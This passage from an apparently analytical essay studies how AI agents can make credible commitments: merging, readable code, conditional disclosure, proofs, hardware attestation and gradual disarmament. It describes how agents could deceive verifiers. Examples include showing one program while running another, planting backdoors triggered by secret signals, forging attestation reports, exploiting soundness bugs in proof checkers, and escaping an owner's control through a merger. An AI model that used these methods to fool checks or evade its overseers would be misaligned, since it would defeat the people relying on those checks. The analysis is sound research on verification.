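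Once both have sent *S*, transferring is also safe. If B fails to transfer, the machine keeps A's four units, as A would have, so A does no worse than if it had stayed out.

Joint construction can support the same range of agreements as program games, including very unequal ones. Dai's aim was to remove the need for courts, not the need for bargaining. The weighted average does not remove it either. Let *w* be the weight on A's payoff, and let the successor decide how many of A's units (*a*) and B's units (*b*) to keep. It maximises

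*w*(*a* − 3*b*) + (1 − *w*)(*b* − 3*a*) = (4*w* − 3)*a* + (1 − 4*w*)*b*.

If *w* is between ¼ and ¾, both coefficients are negative and the successor gives up everything. If *w* is above ¾, it keeps A's four units and gives up B's, so B gets −12 and would have done better to refuse the merger. If *w* is below ¼, A would have done better to refuse. The agents could reach an unequal agreement that both would accept by choosing the weight at random. An even chance between weights of 0.5 and 0.9 gives A an average of 2 and B an average of −6. Dai later turned to cooperative game theory, the study of how parties can divide the gains from binding agreements, because its solutions can ensure that each AI has enough reason to merge.

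Another participant objected that one agent has to transfer first, and that a successor could not safely start behaving differently from the agent it replaced until the other agent had transferred too. The rule in *S* meets this objection. If A transfers first, the machine holds A's four units and waits. B then gets 0 by joining and −8 by staying out, so it joins. If *S* gave up each agent's units on arrival, B would get 4 by staying out and A would get −12.

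The rule works only if the machine can still use A's threats after the move. Some might depend on A's position or its dealings with outsiders, and be worth less when the machine uses them. If the machine can use only *k* of A's four units, B gets 4 − 3*k* by staying out, so it joins only if *k* is at least 4/3. If the machine could use only one unit, B would stay out and A would end up with −11.

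The agents could also transfer their resources visibly, in small steps. If the machine releases units only in matched pairs, each pair raises both payoffs by 2, and neither agent gains by stopping early. If it releases each unit on arrival, A risks less at any one moment, since its payoff falls only from −8 to −9 if B takes the benefit of one unit and stops. But B still has no reason to match the last unit, so small steps alone do not remove the problem. As one participant observed, a protocol that protected every part of a transfer would protect a single large transfer equally well. Some things also cannot be divided, such as a licence or an obligation to a third party.

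The machine also has to recognise a genuine transfer. B might have left other threats with an ally, so A would need some assurance about everyone loyal to B. Distance is an obstacle too, because both parties have to watch the construction.

Dai conjectured that two separately rebuilt agents running the same program could achieve anything a joint machine can. The difference is practical, since separate machines must keep recognising each other and coordinating their decisions. For agents that can edit themselves but not merge, Dai suggested that both adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Two agents on their own would have no such third party.

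Many agents are also not free to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. If A's owner could still rewrite the joint successor, B would be handing its resources to A's owner. Otherwise, A would have used the merger to escape its owner's control.

### Becoming easier to read

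Each agent must be able to understand the program that will act, whichever route they choose. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that early advanced systems may be as opaque as human brains, and that later ones may redesign themselves to be more transparent because trust is profitable.

Such a redesign could make an agent much less capable. An agent that reduced itself to a simple pattern-matcher would be easy to read but could do only what pattern-matchers do. Some researchers in machine-learning interpretability think the loss is usually small, because many models fit the same data about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple. According to the essay, this may not hold for general agents that compete with each other. That seems right for a whole agent, but the rule for a single decision can be as simple as FairBot's, which fits in a sentence.

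Isolating that simple part from the rest is harder. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent could use a trustworthy module in underhanded ways. For example, A would find nothing wrong with a routine in B that faithfully gives up every unit on a list, even if another part of B decides what goes on the list.

Each agent gains 8 from mutual disarmament compared with staying armed. Suppose an agent loses *c* by becoming readable, and *q* is the probability that the other agent can read it and will then disarm. The change is worthwhile only if 8*q* is greater than *c*. An agent that would lose 5 by simplifying itself needs *q* above 5/8.

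That probability depends partly on how the other agent analyzes code, because a program that is clear under one method may not be under another. The agents could explain their methods before modifying themselves, but A's explanation would also show B what A's inspection will miss. Adapting to one reader might also make an agent harder for the next to read. A temporary routine largely avoids this, since the agent can discard it after the encounter.

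If neither agent can read the other, they could jointly build an arbitrator, a much more capable system used only to check their commitments. The essay expresses doubt about how far the extra capability would help, since no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its neural connections. The arbitrator would also have to cost less than the agreement is worth, which in the disarmament example is 16 for the two agents together.

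### Revealing information only to a party that reciprocates

An agent's code may reveal much more than its commitments. It may show the worst deal the agent would accept, or where an attack would hurt it most. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can set conditions on disclosing such information, just as they can on their actions.

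Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Attacking the right place would benefit country 1, but attacking the wrong one would harm it more than the right one would help, so it will not guess. If country 2 lets inspectors in to assess its army, they will also find the weak point.

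A numerical example shows why this leads to war. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war and accepts nothing less, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak, but when country 2 is strong it gets a war worth only 0.2 to it. The low offer is better on average whenever the probability that country 2 is strong is below 2/3. A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but country 1 would then offer only 0.6, which is no better than war, and the inspection would have exposed country 2's weak point. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection, receives the low offer, and fights.

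The ability to prove one's strength is often enough to prevent such failures. If strong parties prove their strength, others will take silence as a sign of weakness, so all but the weakest have a reason to disclose theirs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the work, notes that this can fail when disclosure is costly or when others are unsure whether a party is able to disclose. The weak point shows that it can fail even when neither condition holds.

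Conditional disclosure lets country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself not to attack the weak point and to offer, say, 0.7 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. When country 2 is strong, each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war. A weak country 2 could not get the 0.7 by pretending to be strong, because the inspection would show its true strength.

In the general model, each player's commitment device chooses an action and whether to reveal its owner's private information to each other player. The equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct punishes any departure, as Tennenholtz's does, but each device also reveals its owner's information to exactly those players whose devices are the expected ones.

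Their folk theorem states that the equilibria of this game support exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the moment when a player knows its own private information but not anyone else's. For two players, let *t* be A's private information, *t*′ B's, and *x*(*t*) A's expected payoff from the agreement. B must have some punishment *τ*, which may depend on *t*′, such that for every *t*

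*x*(*t*) ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*t*, *t*′, *a*, *τ*(*t*′))],

where *u* is A's payoff, *a* is A's action and the average E is over what B's information might be. So whatever A privately knows, the agreement must give it at least as much as it could get by defying B and facing the punishment. B does not need to know *t* to punish A, but it must keep *t*′ secret, because A might withstand the punishment better if it knew *t*′. An earlier design by Peters and Szentes revealed information unconditionally, and so supported fewer agreements.

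In 2013, Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for players that cannot verify each other's private information. Her agreements had to be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody could gain by lying about what they knew. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because their players can withhold information but cannot reveal anything false. Their theorem also assumes that the players share the same initial beliefs about one another, submit their devices simultaneously, can all see a trustworthy random signal and, most importantly, are bound by their devices.

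The devices in the theorem recognise only particular partners, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend the ε-grounded FairBot. Their program runs the other program to check whether it would disclose its information and then play its part. A shared random signal makes copies of the program cooperate without simulating each other, all at the same time, so that the simulations stop. The signal does not show how deep in the simulation a program is, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

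A player that departs from this arrangement can gain at most *M*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *M* is the largest payoff available to anyone in the game. If *M* is 1, this limit is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.23 when ε is 0.1. The program may also occasionally reveal its owner's information to a player that cheats.

### Being read by an agent one cannot read

Two agents that swap their full source code reveal everything in it before either program can decide what to withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information, but an agent whose reasoning can't be divided this way could not do so. They also describe a secure box in which each agent puts a copy of itself. The copies read each other in full but can report only what the commitment devices decide. If a copy tries to send out information that the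 other agent's device has refused to release, the box deletes its contents.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trade between developers and AI systems that may not share their goals, includes a similar "negotiation box" in which each side's delegate bargains. During bargaining, an AI might have to admit that its goals differ from its developers', and the developers might have to describe their security measures. Without the box, either side could walk away and use what it had learned. But both sides have to trust the box, and checking it raises the same problem as checking the agents, even if attestation (a signed statement about which program a machine is running) makes it easier.

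If only A is readable, B can exploit any flexibility it finds in A's program. Suppose the program accepts any agreement that leaves A better off than −8. B can then insist on keeping two units while A gives up all four, which gives B 2 and A −6. Being read would harm A less if its program had a fixed rule to disarm only in exchange for full disarmament, because B would have nothing to bargain over. A might even gain from being read if it had committed to an unfair demand before B could commit, although B might have done the same. B could also search A's code for a mistake that makes A disarm when it should not, which would leave A with −12.

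A rule that reveals code only in return for code does not fully protect A. The agents may not be equally good at reading code, so A could receive all of B's and still learn much less than B does. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* predicts that agents with different histories will have different blind spots, some of which would let one agent hide its intentions from another. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that independently trained agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments at all unless their developers coordinate.

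## Checking that the revealed program is the one that will act

Suppose agent B sends agent A the text of a FairBot, a program that disarms if it can prove that its partner will disarm. To verify it, A must establish that the program has the claimed property and that it is the program that will act, which involves four separate questions.

| Question | How B could cheat | What would help A |
|---|---|---|
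| Does the code have the claimed property? | The text contains an exception that A overlooks | A proof about the program |
| Is it the code that runs? | B shows FairBot and runs DefectBot | Attestation |
| Can anyone change it later? | B restores its old self after A disarms | A program that nobody can update, with sole control of the units |
| Can B act by another route? | An ally of B holds more threats | Inspection of the world outside the program |

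Arms inspectors who seal a warehouse face a similar division. They can examine the seal closely, but it is evidence of disarmament only if the weapons are inside and there is no second warehouse. Any check combines a mechanism, such as the seal, with surroundings that determine what its result means. A can test the mechanism against its specification. A knows the surroundings less precisely, from B's history, from institutions and from general knowledge of the world. The first two questions are mainly about mechanisms, and the last is almost entirely about surroundings.

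### Proving what the program does

No general test can answer the first question. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what programs do rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose A had a test that could decide, for any program, whether it gives up its units. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that runs *M* and, if *M* finishes, gives up its units. Testing the new program would therefore tell A whether *M* finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

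A time limit makes the check possible, since A could run B's program until the limit and see what it does. But if the program also reads 30 bits that A cannot predict, such as part of a message, A would have more than a billion cases to try. A does not need a test that works for every program, because it can stay armed against programs it cannot verify, as DUPOC does, and leave B to write one that A can verify.

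B is in a better position to find a proof, because it wrote the program and knows why the program disarms. In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires proofs about an agent's actions instead of its code. The agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. With each tool call, it must submit a proof that the action keeps the contract, however the world responds. The Airlock works out which statement the agent has to prove and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

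In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement that the agent would have to prove is false, and the booking fails. The agent then follows a fraudulent email and tries to send the passport to the wrong address. This also fails because the agent would have to prove a false statement. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud.

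If B placed its four units in an Airlock, under a contract that forbade their use once A had disarmed, A would not have to understand B, because even a hostile and unreadable B would have no valid proof for an attack. But the construction so far covers only one agent under one contract, and it protects A only from threats that B can hand over.

The proofs also depend on the Airlock's descriptions of what its tools do. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) explains that the computer check of its own theorems validates the reasoning inside the formal model, but that applying the result to a real system requires further assumptions. For example, if the model counts four units and B has five, even a flawless proof doesn't cover the fifth.

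### Errors in proof checkers

A proof protects A only if A's checker rejects invalid proofs. People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, each of which has a kernel that checks every step. A soundness error is a bug that makes the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can be enough for a cheating agent to "prove" that its program disarms, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement.

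In 2026 Tristan Stérin used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for faults in proof assistants and found seven soundness errors in Rocq, which its developers have since fixed. He found none in the official kernel of Lean, another proof assistant, but other people found several there that summer.

On 22 July Lean (2026) released a fix for an error that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was safe. Six days later Lean fixed an error that could defeat the recommended procedure too. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this error, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated error in nanoda. In August Lean fixed more errors, including one for which OpenAI's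 internal models had generated an exploit. Nanoda too had accepted a bogus proof based on that error.

These errors matter more to A than to a mathematician, because exploiting them generally takes a proof built for the purpose, and B would gain 4 by building one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay announcing a wager about such proofs, predicts that AI agents that must get past a flawed proof checker during training will learn to exploit its flaws. A one-shot encounter makes this worse, because a later fix can't help an agent that has already disarmed.

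A can reduce the risk by using several checkers and accepting only proofs in a very simple logic. Several of the Lean errors involved elaborate data types, which a proof about a program as short as FairBot could probably avoid.

### Neural networks

An agent that runs on a large neural network may be unable to supply such a proof. Marcellino raised this difficulty in a short forum post, and one reader guessed that it would no longer affect the most advanced systems. Without a proof, A would have to rely on testing the network or examining its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

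Cryptography limits both. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that whoever trains a network can plant behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the network cannot feasibly find such an input. For certain simple kinds of network, even someone with all the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell a tampered network from one trained normally. B could therefore show A a network that disarms in every test but stays armed when it receives the signal.

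The theorem leaves A a partial defence, because the hidden behaviour is useful to B only if somebody can supply the signal. If A controls everything that B's network will read, including any random numbers, it can run the network on exactly that input beforehand. The test and the real decision are then the same computation. If B can add even a short message afterwards, the defence fails. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that a program can behave differently on any input outside the test set, so tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish the real encounter from a test.

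Interpretability researchers look inside networks for the causes of their behaviour, and they can find some planted goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. But those teams knew there was something to find, and nobody had designed the model to withstand that kind of inspection.

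The tools also explain only part of what a network does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how a language model reached particular answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such work can show that a network contains a particular mechanism, but A needs to know that it contains no mechanism for cheating, so B would do better to let a short conventional program make the decision and give its network no access to the units.

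### Which program is running?

Attestation addresses the second question. IETF's *RFC 9334*, an internet standards document, names the parties involved. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides whether to trust the attester. Here B's machine is the attester and A is the relying party, though A could also be the verifier.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this works on AMD server chips. The chip runs a program in a protected area of encrypted memory, often called an enclave, that the machine's other software cannot read or secretly alter. The procedure for B's FairBot would go as follows.

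1. As the machine loads the program, a separate security processor on the chip computes a fingerprint of it. Each piece of the program goes into the calculation along with the result so far, so changing one byte, or the order of the pieces, changes the final fingerprint.
2. A sends B's program a fresh random number.
3. The program asks the security processor for a report containing the fingerprint and A's number. The number shows that B is not replaying an old report.
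4. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD built into the chip.
5. A checks the signature against AMD's certificates, which link the chip's key to a master key that A already knows, and checks that AMD has not revoked them.
6. A calculates the fingerprint that the revealed program should have and compares it with the one in the report. It also checks the settings, for example that nobody has enabled debugging, which could expose the program.

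A matching fingerprint identifies the program but is no evidence that it is safe. As Asad and colleagues put it, the measurement is "identity, not behavior". A FairBot with a hidden exception would have an equally valid report. So A needs both the attestation and a proof about the same text.

A also has to trust that AMD built the chip without a back door, kept its master keys secret and wrote sound firmware, the software built into the chip. A must also trust whoever has physical possession of the machine not to tamper with it. The two agents began without a court or a trusted third party, and attestation gives AMD part of that role. If AMD favoured B, it could certify a false report, and A would have no way to tell.

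Even a genuine report may come from the wrong machine. B could run an honest FairBot on one computer, talk to A from another, and forward A's requests to the first. To prevent this, the program can include a fingerprint of its communication key in the report, which should tie the conversation to the attested machine. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) examines several systems that attest while setting up a secure connection. All the example implementations were vulnerable to this kind of relaying, including one from Meta that had passed an extensive security review.

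### When the owner has the machine

If B owns the computer it runs on, A must trust B not to tamper with the hardware. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM and *TEE.fail*. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both extract secrets through a device placed between the machine and its memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical fingerprints, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. With the same ability, B could make DefectBot look like an attested FairBot.

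Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside what its enclaves are meant to protect against, and AMD takes the same position. Asad and colleagues regard the attacks as confirming that limit. The limit is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer in a large data centre and worries mainly about the operator's software, but A gets little assurance from an enclave when B owns the computer and is also the party being inspected.

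Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server chips. Asad and colleagues note that someone with this secret can forge reports for any firmware version on an affected chip. AMD has patched the attack's starting point, but A might sensibly refuse reports from that generation.

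Both agents could instead run their programs in a data centre that neither controls. TEE Anchor points out that machines in closely guarded buildings are harder to attack physically, but the agents would then have to trust the operator as well as the chip maker. The same concern applies to the Airlock, which also relies on attestation. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host one because the parties check "what runs, not who runs it", but A should also consider who the host is, given the physical attacks.

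Attestation can still be useful when forgery is possible but expensive. B gets 4 by cheating and 0 by disarming when it can deceive its partner, so a forgery that costs more than 4 is not worth making. But the cost per encounter falls if B can use a stolen key against many strangers.

### Later changes and other routes

The fingerprint describes the program at launch. Asad and colleagues stress that it does not cover files the program loads later, or code it downloads or changes while running. If B's attested program is a small launcher that fetches its decision rule from the internet, A has verified only the launcher. The attested text must therefore contain the whole rule and no means of updating it.

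B can also switch the machine off, because the hardware does not guarantee that a program will keep running. If B has another way to use the units, it can show A a perfect FairBot, wait for A to disarm, and then shut the program down. Giving the attested program sole control of the units would prevent this. For example, the units could work only with a new secret key that the program generates and that never leaves the enclave, so switching off the machine would disable them. A would still have to know that B had made every unit require the new key and that no old key worked.

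Proofs and attestation largely cannot answer the fourth question. Even with evidence about B's past purchases and its other machines, A has little hope of showing that B has hidden nothing.

A can tolerate some hiding. Giving up its own four units lowers A's payoff by 4, and each unit B actually gives up raises it by 3, so A gains as long as B gives up more than 4/3 units. If B secretly keeps two of its four, A ends with −6, which is unfair but better than the −8 it would get without the exchange. If B has a fifth unit that it would have kept anyway, A still gains 8 from the exchange of the other four. This tolerance depends on each unit doing the same harm however many remain. If one hidden unit could destroy a disarmed agent, A could not tolerate any hiding.

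### What an agreement gains from a truthful oracle

Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets the four questions aside and proves what would follow from good answers to them. Agents that cannot read each other declare "cooperate" or "defect" through shared software that makes their declarations binding. The paper assumes that an oracle, a source of information the software relies on, is truthful.

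The theorems concern the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. For every two-player game with this order of payoffs, Ondras proves that declaring "cooperate" never does worse than declaring "defect" and sometimes does better. Mutual cooperation is also the only equilibrium where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Ondras also proves a version for many players, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proofs.

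Ondras's theorem assumes that the oracle's reports are true. Ondras gives one simple model of an oracle that meets this condition and one of an oracle that does not, but the Lean proof does not show that any real oracle meets it. Hardware attestation appears only as a design sketch. Stating the assumption explicitly makes it easy to see, but does not solve the problems of forged reports and hidden threats.

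The disarmament example is also harder than a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, an agent that expects the other to cooperate wants to cooperate too, so the obstacle is fear that the other won't. In the disarmament example, an agent still gains 4 by staying armed even if it is certain its partner will disarm. Binding declarations could remove that temptation if the software disarmed both agents when both declared "cooperate" and otherwise disarmed neither. Each agent would then compare a payoff of 0 with one of −8. But the theorems do not cover that case, and an agent able to fool the oracle would have a reason to do so.

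### How good does the check have to be?

If no check can detect cheating, revealing programs achieves nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks identical to the other side and takes any action they like, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomising are those of the original game. In the disarmament example, both agents stay armed.

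A check need not be perfect to be useful, however. Suppose B presents a disguised program that looks like FairBot but keeps all four units, and A's check catches it with probability *q*. If A catches it, A stays armed and B gets the mutual-defection payoff *P*. If not, A disarms and B gets the temptation payoff *T*. An honest program would have earned B the reward *R*. Deceit therefore brings no gain when

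*R* ≥ *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*, which rearranges to *q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 4, *R* = 0 and *P* = −8, the threshold is 4/12, or 1/3. Catching just over a third of disguised defectors is enough to make deceit unprofitable, because a defector that A catches loses twice as much as an undetected one gains.

Honest programs may also fail the check. Suppose each agent's program does so independently with probability *f*, and each agent disarms if the other passes. When A wrongly rejects B, A keeps its units and gains 4. When B wrongly rejects A, A loses 12. If *f* is 0.1, an honest agent averages 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. A disguised defector facing an honest partner averages 4 − 12*q*, so deterring it now requires *q* to be at least 0.4.

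In general, an honest agent averages −8*f*, and deterrence requires

1 − *q* ≤ ⅔(1 − *f*).

The check must pass disguised defectors at most two-thirds as often as it passes honest programs. Rejecting most programs is no use unless the check rejects defectors more often than honest ones.

| Honest programs that fail | Average for each of two honest agents | Smallest *q* that deters deceit | Honest agent's average against a defector at that *q* |
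|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.33 | −10.7 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.40 | −10.4 |
| 30% | −2.4 | 0.53 | −9.9 |
| 50% | −4 | 0.67 | −9.3 |

The agents could compare results before acting and disarm only if both checks pass. A false alarm would then never leave one agent in an honest pair at −12. But with *f* at 0.1, both agents in an honest pair would stay armed 19% of the time, which lowers their average to −1.52 and raises the threshold to 0.46.

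Combining checks can help. A check that catches 30% of disguised defectors and wrongly fails 10% of honest programs is not enough to deter deceit. Requiring a program to pass two independent checks of this quality would catch 51% of defectors and fail 19% of honest programs. The pair would be enough, because the threshold for the share of defectors caught would then be 46%. If one disguise defeats both checks, as one bogus proof defeated both Lean and nanoda, the second check adds nothing against that disguise.

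The relevant *q* is the one for the disguise B chooses. Suppose A's checker always gives the same answer to the same program and would reject 90% of disguises. If B has a copy of the checker, it can test disguises in private until one passes, which would take ten attempts on average. *q* is zero for that disguise, and B can present it to A. To counter this, A could keep part of its check secret or choose the tests at random after B has committed to a program.

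A check good enough to deter deceit may still not protect A much. The threshold depends only on B's payoffs and assumes that B calculates correctly. B may overestimate its disguise, know of a flaw that A does not, or want to harm A. If B cheats anyway and *q* is 0.4, A disarms 60% of the time and averages −10.4, which is 2.4 worse than staying armed.

When honest programs always pass, the threshold does not depend on *S*, the payoff from disarming alone. With *S* at −12 and *q* at 1/3, A does better by taking part than by staying armed if it thinks its partner is more than 25% likely to be honest. If *S* were −100, the same check would deter a calculating partner just as well, but A would need to be about 88% sure of its partner's honesty.

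To keep its average loss against a determined cheat to 0.1, A would have to catch 97.5% of disguises. A could also risk less on a single check by giving up one unit instead of four, which would limit its loss to 1 if the check failed.

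## Giving up threats in small irreversible steps

Two agents that disarm a little at a time may not have to read each other's programs. A and B could each destroy a fraction of a unit, check what the other has destroyed, and continue only if the amounts match. A needs to see that B's units are gone, but it doesn't need to know what B's code will do next as long as the next step is in B's interest. This plan doesn't stop either agent from hiding units.

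Schelling suggested this method in 1960 for two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other did. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) describes his solution, in which one person gives a small amount, the other matches it, and they repeat this so that neither risks more than the latest instalment.

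### Why a known last step ruins the plan

Suppose the agents agree to destroy one unit each per round for four rounds. Each pair of units destroyed raises both payoffs by 2, so both would rise from −8 to 0. But in the fourth round, keeping its last unit is still worth 1 to A, and B will have no later chance to respond. A therefore keeps the unit, and so does B. By backward induction, both also keep their units in every earlier round, as in a repeated game with a known end. This is called unravelling, and it leaves both agents at −8. Cutting the units into a hundred slices over a hundred rounds doesn't prevent it if both know which round is the last.

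Hiding the end date doesn't help if the units are indivisible. The agents hold eight units between them. If only one were left, its owner would keep it, because the other agent would have nothing to give in return. If two were left, an agent that gave one up would get nothing back, because the owner of the last unit would keep it, so neither unit would be given up. The same reasoning applies to every number up to eight, so the agents never give up any units, however many rounds they have.

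A tiny gain can start the unravelling. Suppose each agent halves its threats nine times and gives up the remainder in a tenth round. An agent that keeps the remainder gains less than 0.008 units. If both agents calculate exactly, any gain above zero is enough to undo all ten rounds. A small reward for finishing could prevent this. If each agent received 0.01 once both had disarmed completely, the last step would be worth taking, and so would the nine before it.

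### Steps that shrink but never run out

Now suppose that the agents can divide their units as finely as they like and that no round is certain to be the last. Each step is *r* times the one before. After each round, the process continues with probability *d*. Otherwise the encounter ends and each agent keeps what it still holds. If either agent skips a step, both stop for good.

Let a unit be worth *c* to its owner and cost the other agent *b*. When A's next step is of size *s*, taking it costs A *cs*. If the process survives, B follows in the next round with a step of size *rs*, which is worth *brs* to A. The step is worthwhile if

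*d* × *brs* ≥ *cs*, which simplifies to *dr* ≥ *c*/*b*.

B's step in the current round doesn't appear in the condition, because B takes it at the same time as A's step and A benefits from it whether or not A continues. The same condition applies to later rounds, since each later step by A is paired with B's step one round after it. If *dr* is at least *c*/*b*, A at least breaks even on every pair. Otherwise A loses on every pair and does best to stop immediately. In the disarmament example *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, so *dr* must be at least 1/3.

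The first step must be 4(1 − *r*) for the steps to add up to four units. With *r* = 1/2, each agent gives up two units, then one, then half a unit, and so on. This works if *d* is at least 2/3.

| Rounds completed | Share still armed | Units each agent still holds | Each agent's payoff if the process ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | −4 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.004 | −0.008 |

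A smaller *r* disarms the agents faster, which helps when the process might end at any time. The smallest *r* that satisfies the condition is 1/(3*d*), which gives each agent an average payoff of 4 − 4/*d*. With *d* at 0.9, that is −0.44, compared with −0.73 for *r* = 1/2. But at the smallest *r* each agent is indifferent between continuing and stopping, so the slightest doubt about the partner would end the process. With *r* = 1/2, each agent gains 1.35 times what it gives up at each step.

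Large first steps are also risky. If A gives up two units in the first round and B gives up none, A ends at −10. A could reduce this risk by starting with small steps and making them larger, because the condition only limits how fast the steps can shrink. For example, the agents could give up 0.1 units, then 0.3, then 0.9, then 1.35, and then half as much each time. If B stops in the first round, A loses 0.1 and ends at −8.1. If B stops later, A never ends below that, because it has already gained from B's earlier steps. If the agents instead exchanged all four units at once and B cheated, A would end at −12.

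This insurance reduces the payoff by an average of about 1.5 when *d* is 0.9, because the process often ends before the big steps. When *d* is 0.99, the reduction is less than 0.2.

Unequal arsenals require smaller steps. Suppose A starts with seven units and B with four, and each gives up the same fraction of its own stock in each round. For each unit A destroys, B destroys only 4/7 of a unit, so A needs *dr* to be at least 7/12. At *d* = 0.9, halving would then fail, but an *r* of 0.65 would just work.

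A's threat to stop for good may also be hard to believe, because both agents would still gain by resuming after B skips a step. If B expects A to overlook the lapse, B has a reason to skip more. A could instead insist that B make up the missed step alone before A moves again. B would then gain nothing by skipping it, and A wouldn't have to give up the rest of the exchange.

### Why full cooperation cannot come at once

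*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses a general version of this process. In every period, two players each choose a level of cooperation, which they can never lower afterwards. Each player's payoff in a period falls with its own level and rises with the other's. Players discount payoffs by a factor *δ* per period, which affects their choices in the same way as a survival probability. One of the paper's examples is disarmament, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed. Another is a declining industry in which each firm would like its rival to close factories but would rather keep its own open.

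In an ordinary repeated game, players can punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation. Irreversibility rules that out, and all they can do is refuse to cooperate any further. Write *g*ₜ for the level both players should reach in period *t*, and π(own level, other's level) for a player's payoff. The best way to cheat is to stay at the previous level while the other player moves up, after which both remain where they are. Cheating doesn't pay if, in every period,

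π(*g*ₜ₋₁, *g*ₜ)/(1 − *δ*) ≤ π(*g*ₜ, *g*ₜ) + *δ*π(*g*ₜ₊₁, *g*ₜ₊₁) + *δ*²π(*g*ₜ₊₂, *g*ₜ₊₂) + …

The left side is the cheat's payoff from then on, and the right side is an honest player's.

The players cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would then have anything left to withhold. They also cannot reach their final level in any later period, because the other player would not reward that last step with further cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas conclude that if the players cooperate at all on the best path that treats them alike, cooperation rises every period toward a limit it never reaches. They say Schelling may have been the first to see that irreversibility makes cooperation gradual.

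The disarmament example matches their linear case, in which each further unit of cooperation has the same cost and the same benefit. On the best path in that case, the players have given up a share 1 − *a*ᵗ of the total by period *t*, where *a* = *c*/(*δb*). With the example's numbers, *a* is 1/(3*δ*), the same as the smallest workable *r*. The path approaches full cooperation if *δ* is above *c*/*b*. At or below that value the players never cooperate, because each step would have to be at least as large as the one before, and they would run out of threats to give up.

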